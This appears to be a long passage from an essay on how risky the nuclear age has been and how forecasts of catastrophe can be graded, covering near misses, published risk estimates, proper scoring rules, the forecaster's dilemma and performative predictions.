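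The years without nuclear war are therefore evidence about the total risk the world has already run. To apply them to the future, we need some idea of why there was no nuclear war and whether that reason still holds. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, which is generally critical of nuclear alarm, concedes that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it, so anyone alive will find no such war in their past, however high the risk was. The 81 years without nuclear war are therefore weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction than about the risk of smaller nuclear wars, which would have left people to record them.

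### How near the near misses were

Near misses might supply the missing evidence. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that may have threatened to turn into nuclear war, but they didn't rate how close each one came because experts disagree about that.

The Soviet submarine B-59 shows why. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft pursued it near Cuba without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The story became widely known 40 years later, when Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, which quotes him, says only a third officer's intervention stopped the attack.

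The National Security Archive (2022) has since given a more complicated account. B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on, firing their cannon. The lights dazzled the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who thought war had begun. According to other submariners, he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

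Even this version is uncertain. None of the men who confirmed the order had witnessed the conversation on the tower, and Arkhipov, in his only known public statement about the incident, said merely that the captain could have given such an order. Baum and colleagues cite another account in which the submarine was never close to firing. A nuclear torpedo fired at sea would have ended civilisation only if the American response had led to a much larger nuclear exchange.

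The story of Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a warning of American missiles in 1983, has a similar gap. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that without people like Petrov and Arkhipov, there might already have been a global nuclear war. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had passed the alarm on, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order an attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model false alarms as a sequence of steps like these. In the American version, an alarm has to pass through three conferences, the last of which briefs the president. Petrov stopped the alarm at an early step, and nobody knows how likely the later steps were to stop it.

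Kennedy and his advisers also disagreed about the danger of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war "between one in three and even", though Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that he may have been too pessimistic. Hellman contrasts this with McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said he and his colleagues saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. The estimates may differ partly because Kennedy's covered any war with the Soviet Union, not just a nuclear one.

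If both men meant nuclear war, the peaceful outcome is weak evidence about who was right. It was 99% likely on Bundy's estimate and 50% to 67% likely on Kennedy's, so it favours Bundy by a factor of 2 at most. There is also a reason to raise everyone's estimate of the risk. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and they didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

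### Luck or safeguards

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky. It found that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying the rules, which governments can't rely on happening again.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reached the opposite conclusion from a longer list. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He thinks nuclear war was avoided because the people in charge of the weapons were almost always careful, not because of luck.

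Petrov was part of a working safeguard if nine out of ten officers in his position would have doubted the alarm, but the world was lucky that he was on duty if only one in ten would have. The outcome of a single night doesn't show what other officers would have done.

The whole list of incidents can narrow the range of plausible risk per incident. If each of 60 incidents had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the probability of escaping them all would have been about 0.2%, so they can't typically have been that dangerous. At 1% each, the probability is 55%, and the total risk is equivalent to about 0.7% a year over the 81 years. At 0.01% each, the probability is over 99%. The record therefore doesn't show whether the system was careful and faced a 0.01% risk each time, or was fairly lucky and faced 1%.

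Weapons accidents are somewhat stronger evidence that the safeguards work. In 1980 a worker at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that punctured a fuel tank. The resulting explosion left a nine-megaton warhead lying near the entry gate, but the warhead did not detonate. Arms Control Wonk (2019) asks whether luck could prevent a detonation every time. After many serious accidents and no nuclear explosion, good engineering is a more plausible explanation than luck alone. But these accidents provide little evidence about how a frightened president or captain will behave.

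The known incidents may also be an incomplete sample. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues that other nuclear states are more secretive than the United States, so their close calls are probably missing. For example, the commanders of B-59's brigade left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962 and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.

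### Current estimates

Researchers have tried to estimate today's risk by building models and by asking people. Baum and colleagues set out 14 scenarios in which a state either knowingly strikes first because it feels threatened or launches because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. For each of these two groups, the yearly risk is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that one leads to a launch. They stopped there because quantifying all the scenarios would have required too much guesswork.

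In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by one route. He assumed that 0.06 events a year could start a crisis like the Cuban one, and that each had a one in three chance of doing so. He then gave a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war a year. The highest result is 25 times the lowest because there is no history from which to estimate the last two steps. Baum and colleagues add that the first two rest on just three events.

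In his 2020 comments, Hellman replaced this with a simpler argument. He argued that a risk of 10% a year is too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years would be below 1 in 500. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low, because it would mean expecting current policies to work for about 1,000 years. That leaves 1%, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. The argument against 10% is sound, but the argument against 0.1% depends on intuition, which Hellman supports with an informal poll of about 1,000 people. The years without nuclear war slightly favour 0.1% over 1%.

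Williams and colleagues, who work mainly at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, ran the largest survey. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the two rounds. Most participants were from the United States or Western Europe. The median expert thought that a package of six policies, including a secure crisis communications network, would halve the risk.

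The superforecasters' good record on other questions is a reason to take them seriously, but nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) shows how widely estimates can differ without such a record. In three workshops, 36 experts and forecasters estimated how likely imaginary crises in 2029 were to escalate, step by step, to nuclear strikes on an American state. For one crisis involving China, their estimates differed by a factor of 10^20.

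Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. The Carnegie team thought there was probably no real difference between some of the smallest estimates. But they found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates of the chance of escalation, so readers can't simply discard the numbers from less expert participants.

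Opinions can also change quickly. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 people by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in late 2025. Of those surveyed, 22% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, down from 48% a year earlier. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent saw a 22% chance of nuclear use, the share expecting it could be zero. Still, it's hard to believe that the danger itself halved in a year.

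In 2026 the physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate, put the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year. He says in Ghose's *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'* that this is not a rigorous estimate. He doubled earlier estimates of 1% because treaties had lapsed and conflicts had multiplied. He deduces that people have about 35 years left, which is when the chance of a war having occurred reaches one half. The average wait for a war would be 50 years. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* takes him to mean that there is an even chance of human extinction within 35 years, which would follow only if every nuclear war killed everyone.

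The table also includes a forecast from *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, whose forecasters gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. The table's last column applies each estimate to every year since 1945.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Probability of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Williams and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |
| Experts, Williams and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 82% |
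| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 75% |
| Hellman's 2008 model | Full-scale war from a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 98% to 67% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% | 78% to 8% |
| Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2% | 19% |

Going 81 years without nuclear war would be surprising only if the risk were at the top of Hellman's range. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure can reasonably say the early warners were badly mistaken about the size of the danger, while someone who accepts 1% can say the warners were roughly right and the question is still open.

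Conditions in late 2026 give some reason to expect a higher risk than in the recent past. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each check the other's compliance. Echo Group reported afterwards that no replacement had been signed, and in July the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026) described the situation as "a world without constraints". The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) cites Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, a defence pact between Saudi Arabia and nuclear-armed Pakistan, and renewed interest in independent nuclear weapons among states alarmed by the war in Ukraine. In the Atlantic Council survey, 85% of respondents expected at least one new nuclear power within ten years. The world does have far fewer nuclear weapons than the roughly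 70,000 it had at the end of the Cold War. But most of the quiet years since the early 1970s passed under some agreed limit on the two largest arsenals, so they are a less reliable guide to the years ahead.

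## Grading probability forecasts of catastrophe

Another year without nuclear war would be consistent with both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% a year and David Gross's of 2%, so it wouldn't prove either estimate right or wrong. Forecasting researchers instead use scoring rules, which calculate a score from the stated probability and the outcome.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The simplest rule gives each forecaster a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. The forecasting website Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this rule isn't proper, though it looks sensible, because forecasters can expect a higher score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of nuclear war in the next decade. She can expect 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 points if she says 30%, but 0.7 if she says 0%.

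Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2 and that people now commonly use half of it, so published scores aren't always comparable.

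The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty is short. Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and f the one she announces. She expects a score of (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p, which gives

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on what she announces. The term before it is zero if f = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by announcing what she believes. If she believes the probability is 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 for announcing 30% and 0.70 for announcing 100%.

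The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, and lower is better. Here is how both rules score three forecasts of nuclear war within a decade.

| Forecast | Brier, no war | Logarithmic, no war | Brier, war | Logarithmic, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
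| 100% | 1 | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat false certainty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that forecasters can recover from a wrong claim of certainty under the Brier score but never under the logarithmic one. Snow gave a word instead of a number, so whoever grades him has to choose a probability. If he literally meant 100% and the condition he attached was met, no number of later successes could repair his logarithmic record. If he meant 99%, his logarithmic penalty is 4.6, and if he meant 99.9%, it is 6.9.

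They also differ over rare events. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event has a true chance of 10%. One forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. By the formula above, inaccuracy adds an average of 0.01 to the first forecaster's penalty and 0.0225 to the second's, so the forecaster who called the event impossible ranks higher. The logarithmic score reverses the order because it gives the first forecaster an infinite penalty when the event occurs.

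The paper's conclusion that the Brier score can't be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts seems too strong. A forecaster who knows the true probability and states it does best under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, which differ only in how they rank forecasters who are mistaken. But the logarithmic score is the better choice if we most want to discourage forecasters from dismissing a disaster, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it for threats to human survival. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests keeping the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

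### Calibration, and how many cases it takes

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. If she gave 200 events a 30% chance, roughly 60 of them should have happened.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and almost no help. Her neighbour says 0% on 40 of the days, all of them dry, and 50% on the other 60, half of them wet. He is also perfectly calibrated, but people can use his forecasts to decide when to leave the umbrella at home. His average Brier score is 0.15, which is better than her 0.21.

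Nobody can check whether 30% was the right probability for nuclear war in a given decade, because the decade happens only once. If no war occurs, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 whether the true chance was 1%, 30% or 70%. The score is also the same whether the forecaster studied the question for a year or picked the number at random.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual test for comparing two forecasters over many cases. The test divides the average difference between their scores by the standard deviation of those differences, then multiplies the result by the square root of the number of cases. By convention, a value of about 2 is good evidence that one forecaster is better.

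Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of war every decade, a rival gives 10%, and the rival is right. Each decade without a war adds 0.08 more to the first forecaster's total Brier score than to the rival's, and each decade with a war adds 0.32 less. The difference averages 0.04 per decade with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the rival's lead should reach two standard errors after about 36 decades. If the rival says 20% and is right, it takes about 256 decades.

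That is 360 years in the first case and 2,560 in the second, assuming the decades are independent. The 1950s and 1960s had the same two superpowers and some of the same leaders, so they provide less evidence than two independent decades would.

In practice, researchers pool forecasts on different subjects. Someone who has given probabilities for hundreds of elections, epidemics and border clashes has a record that others can grade. But that record describes the person's judgement in general, and using it to assess their forecasts of nuclear war assumes that the same skill carries over.

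### The forecaster's dilemma and its mirror image

After a disaster, people often ask who saw it coming, but they rarely grade a full set of forecasts. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the economists who had predicted it drew much attention, and people credited them with superior skill.

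If people judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and they demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated cases and three forecasters. The first had all the information available in advance about each case, and the second knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. The third, the "extremist", added a large constant to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all the cases, their average squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96. On just the highest 5% of outcomes they were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist went from last to first, as it also did when the forecasts were probabilities.

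If people grade the forecast only after a war, the expected score loses its no-war term and becomes p(1 − f)², so the forecaster does best by announcing f = 1, whatever they believe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters are tempted to exaggerate because nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster happens, and they get great credit if it does.

The opposite mistake is to judge forecasters only on disasters that did not happen. The expected score is then (1 − p)f², which a forecaster minimizes by always announcing 0%. Anyone who collects failed prophecies of nuclear war is bound to make this mistake, because there has been no nuclear war that anyone could have predicted correctly.

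Imagine 100 international crises, each with a true 10% chance of war, of which 10 end in war. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Forecaster | The 10 wars only | The 90 peaceful crises only | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Always says 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Always says 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecaster ranks first only when the scoring includes all 100 crises, and her Brier score is then only slightly better than that of the forecaster who always says 0%.

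A simple count of hits and misses has a similar weakness, in that a high score wouldn't identify the person who would notice an unusual danger. The programmer Luu graded well-known futurists and other forecasters by the share of their predictions that came true. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, which took real skill, but he did it mostly by making very conservative predictions and opposing other people's bad ones.

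If the grader instead counts a probability as correct whenever it falls on the right side of 50%, 1% and 49% get the same mark. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls this kind of score proper but not strictly proper, because no answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, but other answers can equal it. Someone who believed in 1950 that there was a 40% chance of nuclear war by 2000 would have got the same score by saying there was no chance. A track record that marks each forecast only as right or wrong has the same defect.

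Forecasts can be grouped by the probability they gave, before anyone looks at what happened. Lerch and colleagues show that this avoids the bias that comes from grouping them by outcome. A researcher could gather every occasion on which a serious analyst gave a 30% chance of some large war, and count how many of those wars came. The sample would include the Second World War and the people who expected it.

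### False alarms worth raising

A warning can be a good idea even if it will probably turn out to be a false alarm. Suppose evacuating a block of flats costs £10,000 and prevents £1 million of harm if there is a fire. Evacuating makes sense whenever the chance of fire is above 1%, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A caretaker who evacuates at 5% will find no fire 19 times out of 20. Over 100 such alarms, he spends £1 million and prevents about £5 million of harm.

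Whether the chance of fire really was 5% is a separate question from whether a 5% chance is enough to get people out of bed. The second depends on how much trouble an evacuation causes and how much harm it prevents. If getting out prevented only half the harm, the chance of fire would have to be at least 2% to justify evacuating. A government that hears of a 5% chance of nuclear war this decade faces the same two questions, and a decade without nuclear war doesn't show that it was foolish to take precautions.

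Some scholars argue that a scoring rule should punish underestimating a threat to human survival more than overestimating it, because underestimating is a much worse error. Karger and colleagues disagree. They want forecasters to give honest probabilities and policymakers to give more weight to the worse error when deciding what to do, a separation they call a "firewall between accuracy and advocacy". In their view, if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials instead of inflating the number.

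It seems right to keep the stakes out of the probability, because otherwise they count twice. Suppose the real chance of fire is 0.5%, but the fire brigade reports 5% because fires are so terrible. The caretaker compares 5% with his 1% threshold, which already allows for how terrible fires are, and evacuates when he shouldn't. He also can't tell what the brigade really believes.

The drawbacks of precautions need equal care. Residents who have stood in the rain for 19 false alarms may stay in bed at the twentieth alarm. Some precautions are themselves dangerous, as Russell's proposed ultimatum to the Soviet Union would have been. The rule also breaks down if the loss is infinite, because the threshold is then zero and any imaginable danger justifies any expense. Protecting against every extreme risk would cost governments far more than they have, so they need probabilities to set priorities.

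### Forecasts with nobody left to grade them

Only survivors can grade a forecast of human extinction, so the mistake of judging only the disasters that didn't happen is unavoidable. Even under the Brier and logarithmic scores, which are proper in theory, the best-scoring forecast is therefore always 0%. Prize money creates the same incentive, because nobody would be alive to collect it after correctly predicting extinction.

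Most of the early warners feared the end of civilisation, and forecasts of that are easier to grade than forecasts of human extinction because people might survive to check them.

People may also not know how to express very small probabilities. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events. Most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%.

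The wording of a question can change people's estimates enormously. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader highlighted a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. The reader suspected that asking for a percentage draws people towards numbers from 1 to 99. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but practised forecasters were probably less susceptible.

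### Short-run questions and other people's forecasts

Nobody can grade these forecasts directly, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to ask about events that should be connected with the catastrophe but whose outcomes will be known within a few years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using several such indicators, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the others, so that each adds new information. For nuclear war, suitable questions might be whether a new country will test a bomb by 2030, or whether two nuclear states will exchange fire.

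Any proper scoring rule can be used to grade forecasts of events such as tests and border clashes. But a person may predict these events very well and still have no idea how often they lead to nuclear war, and most of the disagreement is about that last step.

Another substitute is to score people on how well they predict the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. The results are available within days, even for a question about the year 2100.

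Rewarding people for agreeing doesn't obviously lead them to the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects such modelling to lead to the same answer, then only 500 million is stable.

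The method has known weaknesses. A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic has a reason to copy its optimism. Someone who has read an obscure but important article has a reason to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. The paper proposes large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only about a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

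In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, people who predicted each other's estimates were as accurate as people graded with a proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than a control group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody has a figure for how likely a nuclear war would have been during the Cold War without the warnings, but the same method could in principle produce one.

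That number would be an informed opinion, though, and the method can't detect an error that all the skilled forecasters share. An analyst in 1960 might have scored very well by predicting his colleagues' inflated forecasts of how many countries would soon have the bomb. The experiment used questions whose answers the researchers could check, so it doesn't rule out shared errors on questions about the distant future, where nobody can check the answers.

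*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of minds in computers, cautions that skill at predicting one's peers may not reveal much about how accurate one's own views are. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that relies less on opinion. Traders would submit evidence as well as bets, and the market would be settled using that evidence, which outsiders could at least inspect.

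### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried both substitutes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They first forecast alone, then joined teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. They paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

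The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. Readers of the announcement put the median forecasts of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55% for the experts and 0.074% for the superforecasters, still a sevenfold difference. If humanity reaches 2100 without such an extinction, the outcome will favour the superforecasters' figure by a Bayes factor of only about 1.005.

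The participants who were best at predicting other participants' estimates gave lower estimates of every risk. This seems to support the lower estimates, though it may partly reflect who took part. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and more than half of the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were low. Someone with low estimates could therefore have predicted the group well without any special insight. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

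Hardly any of the participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners should, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

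By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Their logarithmic penalties are 3.8 and 2.5 respectively, while their Brier scores are close, at 0.95 and 0.84.

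Individual participants did not beat a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change. The institute explains that this rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Always predicting no catastrophe will score well in any period without one, so the rule's success is no reason to trust it about nuclear war.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

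Better indicators might help, but a follow-up project on AI risk in 2023 was discouraging. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. The best question they found was expected to close only about 1 point of the 25-point gap.

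More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including those on nuclear weapon use with significant casualties. Most forecast probabilities of catastrophe by that date were very low, so if no catastrophe occurs, optimists and pessimists will get nearly the same score.

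## Grading forecasts that change what happens

The Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty only if announcing a forecast has no effect on the event. The nuclear warners hoped their forecasts would have a large effect. A forecast whose publication affects its outcome is called a performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, gives the everyday example of a predicted fastest route that becomes congested because many drivers follow the prediction.

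### How a forecaster gains by steering events

Even a forecaster who announces the true probability p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. Normally she can't reduce this penalty, but if her forecast can change the probability, she can improve her score by making the more likely outcome even more likely.

In the earlier example, the risk of nuclear war is 60% without a warning and falls by half a percentage point for each point of risk the forecaster announces. The self-consistent forecast, the one that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it, is 40%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. If she announces 42.5% instead, the risk falls to 38.75% and her expected score improves slightly, to about 0.239. The lower risk makes the outcome more predictable, which improves her score by more than her small error worsens it.

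That exaggeration does no harm. But suppose the risk without a warning is 90%. The self-consistent forecast is then 60%, but she gets her best expected score by announcing 57.5%, which raises the risk to 61.25%. Because war is already the more likely outcome, she improves her score by understating the danger and so making war even more likely.

The problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. Under such a rule, only an honest forecast normally earns the best expected score. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for each of these rules, there are situations with a single self-consistent forecast in which the forecaster can expect a better score by announcing a different one. If responses change smoothly with the forecast and could follow a wide range of patterns,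 the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

They also found that, under the Brier score, the gap between the announced probability and the resulting one is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In both examples above, this limit is half of 7.5 points, or 3.75 points, and the gap equals it.

If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes, but the stakes have to vary wildly. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, such as "no nuclear use", "limited use" and "full-scale war", no proper scoring rule can remove the error.

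Alan Chan reached a similar result in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* for two patterns of response to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk of war is 30%, and that announcing a figure will move the risk a quarter of the way towards that figure. Under the Brier score, she does best by announcing 20%. If extreme forecasts instead push the risk towards 50%, she does best by announcing a figure above 30%. Under either pattern, announcing her private belief gives the best expected score only if that belief is 0%, 50% or 100%.

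Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and fining her if an audit shows that she misreported. This works if larger errors are more likely to fail the audit, but then the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, which for nuclear war is what the forecaster is being paid to estimate.

Grading forecasts on accuracy isn't always enough, either. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecasts affect whether depositors start a run on a bank. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

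### One forecast for each policy

If people's responses to a forecast change abruptly at some threshold, there may be no accurate public forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, discuss this as the prophet's dilemma. In their example, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and otherwise do nothing. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so every possible forecast is wrong.

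A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving a separate forecast for each action people might take. The forecast "100% without distancing, 0% with it" remains correct after policymakers read it and order distancing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly makes separate temperature forecasts for several pollution scenarios.

This repair works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of policy. Boeken and colleagues proved that no weaker condition guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists when the forecaster knows only which things can affect which. The nuclear case might not meet this condition. Even if neither government changed its arms policy, a published forecast of "60% if the arms race continues" could make commanders more likely to believe a false alarm, and the risk under a continued race would then no longer be 60%.

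A conditional forecast can also be right about the branch people take but wrong about the one they don't. Boeken and colleagues call being right about the branch taken observational correctness, and being right about the other counterfactual correctness. A forecaster can exploit the fact that only the branch taken produces an outcome.

They show how with an example that they adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Put in terms of arms policy, suppose a government wants a lasting settlement with its rival. Restraint has a 50% chance of producing one and an arms race has a 25% chance. The government will choose whichever policy the forecaster rates higher. If she reports both figures honestly, it chooses restraint and her expected Brier score is −0.25. (Boeken and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the score, so a number closer to zero is better.)

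Now suppose she says that restraint has only a 20% chance. The government then chooses the race, which halves its chance of a settlement. She told the truth about the race, and her expected score improves to about −0.19. Nobody can detect her lie from the outcome, because the government never tried restraint.

She may even improve her score by giving a false forecast for the option the government chooses. Suppose the government will race only if her forecast is 40% or lower for restraint and 40% or higher for the race. If she reports 40% for both, she overstates the race's true chance by 15 points, but her expected score is −0.21, compared with −0.25 if she is honest.

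Boeken and colleagues generalized cases like this into an impossibility theorem. If a scoring rule uses only the outcome and the forecast for the chosen policy, and its designer doesn't know how people will turn forecasts into policies, the rule can't guarantee an honest forecast even for that policy. The theorem applies whenever a slightly wrong forecast of something predictable can score better than a perfect forecast of something unpredictable, as it can under the Brier and logarithmic scores. It holds even if the forecast affects events only through policy, and even if every policy always has some chance of being chosen.

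### Other ways to pay a forecaster

One partial remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the government. In the arms example, she would then want restraint too. But she would earn just as much by reporting 99% for restraint and 98% for the race as by telling the truth, since the government would choose restraint either way.

Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy about the chosen policy, small enough that the forecaster would never give up a better policy to get it. In the example, restraint is 25 points more likely to succeed, so accuracy has to count for less than a quarter as much as success. With the bonus, she will report restraint's chance of success truthfully, but she can still report any figure below 50% for the race.

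Under this scheme, a warner in 1960 who persuaded governments to show restraint would have received credit for the peace that followed, however badly she had exaggerated the danger of an arms race. Historians can't use the scheme to determine whether an arms race would have led to war, though it may be a sensible way to reward advisers.

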